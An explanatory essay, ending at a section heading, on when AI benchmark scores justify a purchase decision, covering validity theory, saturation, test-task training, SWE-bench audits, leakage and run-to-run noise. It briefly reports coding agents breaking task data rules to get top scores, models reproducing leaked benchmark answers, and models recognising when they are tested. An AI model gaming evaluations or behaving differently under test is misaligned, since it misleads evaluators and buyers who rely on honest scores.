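# When a benchmark result is good enough to act on: benchmark validity and decision validity

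## What a benchmark score says and what a decision needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. GPQA, for instance, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SWE-bench is a set of programming problems. A run is one complete pass of a system through all the tasks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system solved. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by benchmark score.

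Researchers first used benchmarks to find out whether a new method beat an old one. Companies now also look at scores when they choose products, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by the systemic risk they pose. A score has to meet more requirements to support these decisions than to compare methods.

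Suppose a firm that handles 100,000 customer-support tickets a month wants a language model to answer them. On a public benchmark of 500 tasks, model A scored 71.0% and model B scored 68.0%, with each model run once. The firm cannot conclude from these scores that it should buy A, even if both scores are correct and the benchmark tests the ability it claims to test. The scores describe performance on 500 tasks that somebody else chose, while the firm's decision depends on how well each model would answer its future tickets, what each model costs, and the consequences of wrong answers.

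### Validity for a use

Educational and psychological testing has dealt with this gap for about a century, under the name of validity. By the traditional definition, which Brown and Hudson repeat in *Validity of criterion-referenced tests* (2002) before turning to newer views, a test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is claimed to measure. Bandalos, in *Reliability and Validity* (2018), explains why specialists found this definition inadequate. Many tests are meant to measure constructs, which are abilities or traits, such as reasoning or extroversion, that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from results. Many constructs are so hard to define that nobody can establish whether a test measures them. The definition also leaves out how people use the result. A test of extroversion based on how loudly someone talks would probably be a poor guide to who will make a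 good telemarketer.

The current definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its first chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Under this definition, validity is a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and the *Standards* rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

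One of their examples is a mathematics test whose scores may be used in three ways. If a school uses them to place a student in a suitable course, the score has to mean that the student will benefit from a certain kind of teaching. If the school uses them to endorse a diploma, the score has to mean that the student has mastered a set curriculum. If they inform a college's admissions decision, the score has to mean that the student will probably succeed with college-level work. The test is the same each time, but a study showing that it places students well is no evidence that it should be used to decide who moves up a year, let alone which teachers are doing a good job.

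Even a single use of a test depends on several assumptions. A school that uses a test to decide who is ready for an advanced course assumes that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers those skills, that scores would be similar on other sets of questions, that extraneous skills such as writing ability don't unduly affect scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. Strong evidence for one assumption doesn't reduce the need for evidence for the others. For example, an employer whose hiring test predicts job ratings very well must still check whether the ratings are a sensible measure of job performance.

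The Standards also require a test's developer to supply evidence for the uses the developer intends, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose to justify that use. The support firm therefore has to show that the public benchmark is valid for support tickets, unless the benchmark's makers advertised it for that purpose.

### Benchmark validity and decision validity

Benchmark validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Decision validity here means the degree to which a result, given its uncertainty, justifies a particular choice by a particular decision-maker.

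The Standards treat validity evidence as necessary for using a test, but add that the decision to use it generally also depends on costs, benefits and consequences. In one of their cases, a school district tests young children and turns away those with low scores. If the scores predict how well children perform on kindergarten tasks, the district can read them as a sign of readiness. But the scores don't support the further claim that turning low scorers away does children the most good, because those children may be the ones who would gain most from attending.

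People with the same evidence can also reasonably make different decisions. Two employers might both know that a personality test predicts an aspect of job performance, and that some applicants think worse of a company that uses it because the test seems to invade their privacy. One might drop the test for that reason and the other might keep it, without either misreading the scores. A benchmark therefore has no decision validity of its own, since two firms can look at the same leaderboard and rightly buy different models.

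The term "decision validity" is arguably redundant, since the Standards already tie validity to use, but it keeps price, volume and the consequences of a mistake in view. Discussions of validity in AI easily leave these out. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that such discussions, where they happen at all, mostly concern the fit between a measurement and what it is meant to evaluate.

The term "decision validity" has an earlier history in criterion-referenced testing, which compares a student with a fixed standard instead of with other students, usually to make a decision such as pass or fail. Hambleton and Novick, in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, aimed to improve the "decision-making accuracy" of such tests with a Bayesian estimate of each student's mastery that also uses information from the rest of the group. In 1980 Linn, in *Issues of Validity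 for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, quoted Hambleton's demand that testers validate both "the descriptions and decisions" they base on scores. In the same journal issue van der Linden, in *Decision models for use with criterion referenced tests*, proposed analysing the reliability and validity of mastery decisions with a standardised form of the Bayes risk, the expected loss under the best available decision rule. Cambridge's *Key terms and symbols* lists the exact phrase "decision validity" among the key terms for Brown and Hudson's textbook, alongside "cut-point", "false positives", "masters" and "non-masters".

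More recent work on examinations uses the terms decision accuracy and decision consistency. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* gives the example of an exam with a pass mark of 70%. A student who has mastered 90% of the learning objectives will very probably pass, but one who has mastered 72% may fail through bad luck despite deserving to pass. Raising the pass mark lets fewer unprepared students through but fails more prepared ones.

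In that tradition, a decision places a person above or below a cutoff, and the analyst asks how often that placement is correct. Choosing between AI systems also involves comparing rival products and their prices, so the older meaning covers only part of the choice. Decision validity is not a settled term in AI, and writers who address the same problem use their own terms for it.

### Direction and level

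The machine-learning researcher Sanmi Koyejo offers one such pair of names in *Compass and certificate* (2026). The paper opens with a familiar disagreement. A policy researcher complains that benchmarks are broken, because a high score certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and that the field would be blind without them. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they have different uses of the score in mind. Interviews with practitioners showed much the same split between people in research and those in product and policy work.

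A developer who has just changed a model mainly needs to know whether the new version is better than the last. A benchmark that overstates every version's score by ten points still allows that comparison. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for the public needs the score itself to be accurate, and a ten-point overstatement could be disastrous. Koyejo calls the first use a compass and the second a certificate. Evaluators of public programmes have had terms for these two uses since 1967, when Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, done during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, done at the end to judge whether it works.

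A benchmark's ranking of models can hold up on a new test even when their scores change. Koyejo cites a re-test of the image benchmark ImageNet, in which accuracy fell but the order of the models hardly changed. Koyejo takes this as proof only that a ranking can hold. The new test was a fresh, harder sample of the same kind of task, and other pressures, such as training some models more heavily towards the test than others, can also change the order. Using a benchmark to rank models therefore requires separate evidence that the ranking is reliable.

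Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A developer who misreads a formative signal loses a training cycle pursuing a gain that doesn't exist. When a system passes a summative bar before it is ready, the people harmed are usually its users, who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo grants that this is a rule of thumb, because some summative decisions have low stakes, and benchmark-chasing during development can shape a product that later does harm, though only if the final check fails to catch it. The problem is hardest for regulators. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before deciding, but a regulator often has to rely on public, standardised evidence gathered beforehand, and the companies it regulates will optimise for whatever bar it writes into the rules.

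According to Koyejo, most trouble begins when someone takes a score produced for one use and applies it to another without new evidence. The support firm, an outside decision-maker, is about to do this by using a benchmark ranking to decide which model to buy. To choose between A and B, it needs at least the direction of the difference, meaning which model does better, on its own tickets. If A costs more than B, the firm also needs to know how large A's advantage is. And if it wants either model to answer customers with no employee checking, it needs to know that model's level of performance, because the level determines how many of the 100,000 monthly tickets will go wrong.

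### How far a claim goes beyond the test

Koyejo's distinction identifies when a score is used to support a conclusion it doesn't justify, but it doesn't measure how far that conclusion is from the score. Salaudeen and colleagues, including Koyejo, address this by separating the instrument (say, a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad), the measurement (the system solved 15 of 20, or 75%), the evaluation (it is proficient at competition-level algebra) and the claim (it reasons about mathematics as well as a human). Each step adds interpretation, and the last adds a great deal.

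The first question in the scheme is whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same framework, says that high accuracy in arithmetic may well support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly supports the claim that the model is intelligent. The next question is whether the claim concerns the same thing that the test measured. If it does not, one must determine whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim requires. Salaudeen and colleagues sort that evidence into five kinds.

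| Kind of validity | General question | The question for the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Do the 500 tasks include anything like a disputed refund? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict later outcomes? | Do models with higher scores resolve more tickets? |
| Construct | Does the test capture the intended ability, and only that? | Does the score reflect skill at support work, or familiarity with the test format? |
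| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does A keep its lead with the firm's own software and instructions? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Will staff stop checking A's answers because it came out ahead? |

Criterion validity is predictive when the score forecasts a later outcome, and concurrent when it agrees with another validated assessment under the same conditions. Construct validity requires that the parts of the test reflect the structure of the ability, that scores correlate with other measures of that ability (convergent validity), and that the test distinguishes that ability from others (discriminant validity).

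The Standards describe validity as a single concept with several sources of evidence, rather than a list of kinds, partly so that nobody treats one kind as a substitute for another. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds separate to show which ones matter most for a given claim, which is more useful to a buyer. If the firm has evidence that scores on a benchmark reliably predict how many tickets a model will resolve, it can use them even if researchers never agree on what construct the benchmark measures. So a benchmark could serve a particular decision well even if it is doubtful that it measures what its makers say it does.

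GPQA is the worked example. A narrow claim is that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences the test covers. GPQA measures this almost directly, so content and external validity matter most. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which supports the test's validity, although some subfields may be missing. A claim about scientific question-answering in general also needs criterion validity, but GPQA's own paper offers little evidence of it and doesn't check whether scores predict performance on later specialised assessments. The broadest claim, that the system has a general ability to reason, needs all five kinds of validity, and it is unclear whether GPQA even separates reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorisation. The same scores therefore give fair support to the narrow claim and very little to the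 broadest one. Salaudeen and colleagues count this in the benchmark's favour, because an imperfect test is still useful for narrow claims.

The firm's claims also become progressively broader. The first, that A solved more of the 500 tasks than B in one run, is the measurement itself. The second, that A would also do better on new tasks of the same kind, goes slightly beyond it. The third, that A would resolve more of the firm's tickets, is about a different criterion and needs evidence linking benchmark performance to ticket resolution. The fourth, that A is better at customer service, is about a construct. The firm doesn't need to establish the fourth claim, because its purchase depends on the tickets.

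Salaudeen and colleagues recommend a procedure for the final step, from a supported claim to an action. The people involved state in advance how much risk they will accept, mark where the evidence is weak or strong, demand more evidence where errors could do more harm, review the case with outside experts, and record the decision with its reasons. The same claim and evidence can then lead to a "go" in one setting and a "no-go" in another. The procedure is a sensible way to deliberate, but it does not specify how large a lead the firm needs or how sure the firm must be of that lead. To answer those questions, the firm needs statistics and some account of costs.

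### The chain from score to choice

A buyer has eight questions to consider between seeing the two published percentages and making a purchase, and not all of them deserve equal effort. A firm that can switch models next month at little cost may leave several only partly answered, but one about to sign a long contract, or to let a model issue refunds unsupervised, has reason to examine each one carefully.

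1. Does the benchmark measure the ability that its makers claim for it?
2. Would A and B score about the same if someone repeated the test, or set it up differently?
3. Is the gap between 71.0% and 68.0% a real difference between the models, or could chance have produced it?
4. How secure is A's place on the leaderboard, given all the other models on it?
5. Does a lead on these 500 tasks carry over to other tasks, and to the firm's tickets?
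6. Does the model handle the same ticket equally well every time, or does a good average hide erratic results?
7. With the remaining uncertainty, is A's likely advantage worth its price and the cost of being wrong?
8. What should the firm test on its own work before it commits?

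## Whether the benchmark measures what it claims

A score can be precise and still measure something other than the ability the benchmark is named for. Some faults mainly shift the level of the scores. For instance, a broken question that no model can answer lowers every score but doesn't change the order of the models. Other faults can also change the order, as when one model gains a point because only it was trained on a question. Faults that change the order matter most to a buyer choosing between two models.

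### Vague and contested constructs

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers define what they measure. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

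Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one ("harmlessness" is an example). So only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

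Benchmark makers often chose tasks for convenience. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers took all their material from easily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of it in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

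These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which buyers may well see more often than academic benchmarks.

A vague construct affects what a reader can conclude from a benchmark's scores, but not the scores themselves or the order of the models on the questions asked. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but see a problem with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The order becomes less secure when a benchmark averages several abilities, because a different mix of questions could put another model first,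 and 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a composite. Irrelevant demands can also widen the gaps between models. For example, complicated instructions may lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's, even if the two are equally good at the skill being tested.

### Training for the type of task

Even a well-defined benchmark can reward preparation more than ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test's own questions, which is generally considered cheating, from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the type of test to prepare a model. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable,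 but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

They tested 56 base models, meaning models without later tuning to follow instructions, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They wanted to compare models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this equation:

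A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. Scores start to rise above guessing at c, and α is how steeply they rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal training computation. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

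The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions. In the standard versions of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there shrank to 0.8 points.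 The questions required the same knowledge in both formats, so greater knowledge doesn't explain most of the lead, and memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

Training on the test task changes the order of models as well as the level of their scores. Before the models were given the same training on the task, the Qwen 1.5 family beat the Llama 2 and Pythia families at equal computation. Afterwards, none of the three was ahead. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended this comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It compared the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Giving every model the same task training before testing raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs.

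Some apparent gains in reasoning may also come from familiarity with the task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other groups had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions' published scores were 27% higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one question with its answer, followed by the benchmark's questions without answers. In this second stage, they rewarded a model when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the average gap nearly vanished. One tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept a consistent lead, so not every gain came from familiarity.

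It is debatable whether the extra training reveals an ability or creates one. Training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems may well teach a small model some mathematics, in which case two models that score the same afterwards were not necessarily equally able before. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters in the study of 56 models and 14 billion in the study of 61.

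A buyer who will use a model as sold may not care why it does well. If the model has had more practice at the buyer's type of task, it is the better product for that task. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging models that are ready to deploy. Equal preparation is more relevant to a firm that plans to train the model further on its own data. The support firm has a different concern, because its customers don't ask multiple-choice questions and skill at answering them is of little use to it.

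Developers have good reason to keep preparing for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (ICML 2026) treats the contest between them as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model instead gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by underlying quality. Organisers would need permission to tune each model, which is hard to get for closed models.

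### Saturation

As models improve on a benchmark, the best scores bunch together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They studied 60 text benchmarks, taking the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on each, and calculated:

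R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, the typical error that chance would produce in it. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

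Akhtar and colleagues' finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is much less secure than their ordering of benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. A benchmark with 500 questions then counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on it and the fifth-best 76%, the standard error of the gap is about 12 points and S is 0.90 (very high). With all 500 questions counted, the standard error is 2.6 points and S is 0.10 (low). When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark in the sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but the order from most to least saturated was much the same (a correlation of 0.92).

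Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with questions written by experts seemed to be less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age.

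Saturation mainly affects the ranking of the top models, because small differences between them become hard to tell from chance, but their scores can still be informative. If a benchmark is valid and the best models score close to 100%, they have probably mastered the task, and a buyer who needs only that task can choose among them on price. A high S isn't enough to show mastery, because S depends mostly on the gap between the models and would also be high if all five scored around 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching below the ceiling "stagnation" and note that either the models or the benchmark may be the cause.

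### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In early 2026 OpenAI addressed this question for the best-known test of AI coding, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report or request, and the model must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests, some of which come from the human programmer's original fix. Many of these tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three engineers and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

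Developers soon treated it as the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, says its scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and companies' plans for adopting AI tools. He also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, in which respondents routinely used outside benchmark scores to help choose a model.

Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, a solution could pass only if it created a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%,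 the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, and faults of this kind are more likely in those tasks, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already within three points of that.

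Impossible tasks lower every model's score without changing the ranking, unless some models have another way to pass them. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen over the previous six months.

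To look for leaked tasks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to prompt each model for memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too, because gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

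This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each gained. If every developer trains on the same public code, leakage may raise all the scores by similar amounts and have little effect on the ranking. The effect on long coding tasks may also be modest. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than short ones, and that further training on fresh data weakens the effect of a leak. But Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks with public questions. It found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may exist because common types of problem are also easier.

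Even without leakage, models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their safety scores may not describe how they behave in use.

The case against SWE-bench Verified is strongest for the leading models, which score near its ceiling. Weaker models still fail many sound tasks, so the benchmark may separate them well enough. Epoch AI labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed" but still runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

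OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

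Some of these faults made Pro harder, but some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least ten points on broken tasks. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the answer. Those ten points could easily change the order of two models with close scores.

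### Publishing an audit trail

To avoid a repeat, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a score would also disclose how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. At the launch of GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained.

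The separate score would help a buyer most. If model A leads model B on the full benchmark but not on the clean part, A's lead depends on faulty tasks. Buyers can't do this check with OpenAI's two audits because, as Ganhotra points out, the company didn't identify each faulty task when it published its findings.

The main difficulty with auditing a benchmark is the labour. OpenAI assigned three engineers to each task and needed about 5,100 reviews to create SWE-bench Verified, yet many faults still got through. The later audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more reviews, and having five engineers check each of the 286 suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430. A large company can pay for this, but a university group that maintains a benchmark might not be able to. AI agents are making audits cheaper, though on SWE-bench Pro they labelled fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did.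 Such disagreement is also a problem, because the score on the "clean" tasks will depend on who decided which tasks were clean.

Openness can also shorten a benchmark's useful life. Future models could learn how to pass the tests from a published list of hidden requirements, and a private benchmark loses much of its protection once its tasks are public. A list that only identifies the faulty tasks would reveal far less. Publishing one seems a reasonable minimum to ask of OpenAI, since its reviewers have already found those tasks and it would take almost no extra work.

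Even a benchmark that passed every check here would not be enough to decide a purchase. If the support firm's 500 tasks were marked correctly, no answers had leaked, and neither model had been trained for the format, the firm could trust the two scores as a record of one run each. But it would not know whether a second run would give the same result.

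## How much a score changes when the test is repeated or set up differently

The support firm could check model A's 71.0% by running A through the same 500 tasks again with the same set-up. The test's repeatability is how closely the results of such runs agree. The firm could also change the set-up, for example by using different instructions or a different harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records its answers). Averaging several runs with the same set-up reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a set-up that suits one model better than another.

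### Why identical runs give different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs should be identical.

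In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order depends on the hardware and on how the software groups different users' requests to process them together. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, other users' requests may also affect which parts process a given token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured variation at temperature 0 and considers these mechanisms the likely causes, but did not test them.

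A model bases each new token on all the text before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a model had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework. Both runs were at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run went on to "search for" the relevant class and the other to "check" the source code. The first looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

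Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point where repeated attempts diverge. For one tested model, the median attempt diverged at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, which is still early in a long task. Temperature 0 can also change the model's performance. The same model solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so a tester who chose 0 for repeatability would have measured a much weaker system than the one people use.

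### How far scores move between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, for example, averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and was no smaller at temperature 0.

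The ranges are wider than the usual difference between two runs because they compare the highest score in ten runs with the lowest. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two random runs differ by about 1.7 points on average. Even so, two equally good models tested once each would show a gap of 3 points or more, like A's lead over B, about one time in six.

A common approximation gives the number of runs each model needs:

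n ≈ 16 · s² / d²

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the gap to be detected. This many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap that large at the 5% significance level. With s at 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs of each model and a 1-point gap takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per model, which few testers can afford. A 5-point gap takes only two runs of each model, so noise between runs is less of a concern for large leads. More runs make the score on the same 500 tasks more exact, but they don't show how the models would do on other tasks.

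All three models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the best solved about 64% of the tasks. There is less evidence on the leading commercial models of 2026, and it is mixed. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the same conversational questions ten times each. Repeated answers from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely varied in quality, while those from two older open-weight models varied noticeably. Scores on long tasks seem to be less stable. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 106 office tasks, most of which took more than 100 steps. Across four models, counting the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt. This shows that results on individual tasks vary a lot, but not how much the average over all 106 would change from one run to the next.

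An average score can stay steady across runs even when many of the results behind it change. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-range coding model five times on 32 tasks. On half the tasks, it passed the automatic checks in some runs and failed them in others. Yet their overall index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. By their counts, the pass rate alone would have varied by about 6 points from run to run, but it is one of six equally weighted measures in the index, and the other five varied much less.

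A firm that wants an agent for one particular job has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, scored by how often the program rated a late flight as riskier than a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.95 percentage points, but the standard deviation across runs of a typical pairing was 1.07 points. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

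Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a single run was enough to show that the agents were useful. However, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven best results. A team that kept the highest-scoring run from a large batch would probably have chosen one that broke the rules.

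### Instructions and answer formats

Rewording the instructions often makes little difference to a score, but leaving one out can make a large difference. In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, four wordings of the prompt for the multiple-choice test MMLU gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the models' responses hit the length limit before they reached a choice. Messing excluded that wording. If the cut-off responses had been included and counted as wrong, differences between prompts would have accounted for 70% of the score's variance instead of 2.7%. Messing also cites an extreme case from a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points.

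The required answer format can affect scores even more than the wording of the question. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) gave 42 model deployments five requests for particle-physics software, each in two versions. The model had to write commands in the software's own syntax in the first version, but only fill in named fields in the second, where an ordinary program turned them into commands. The physics was the same, but the average score rose from 0.418 in the first version to 0.902 in the second, on a scale of 0 to 1, and complete passes rose from 21 to 159 out of 210. All but one of the deployments scored higher in the second version.

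Part of that difference came from the scoring. The scoring program rejected commands that a model had wrapped in code-formatting marks, but ignored the same marks around the named fields. Singh and Vempati could rescore the original responses for 17 of the deployments. When they ignored the marks in both versions, commands passed 11 times out of 85 and fields passed 72 times. When they rejected the marks in both, the counts fell to 2 and 20. Fields did better under either rule, but ignoring the marks produced several times as many passes. The right rule depends on the use. A buyer whose software strips the marks has no reason to count them as errors.

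### Harnesses and access to outside help

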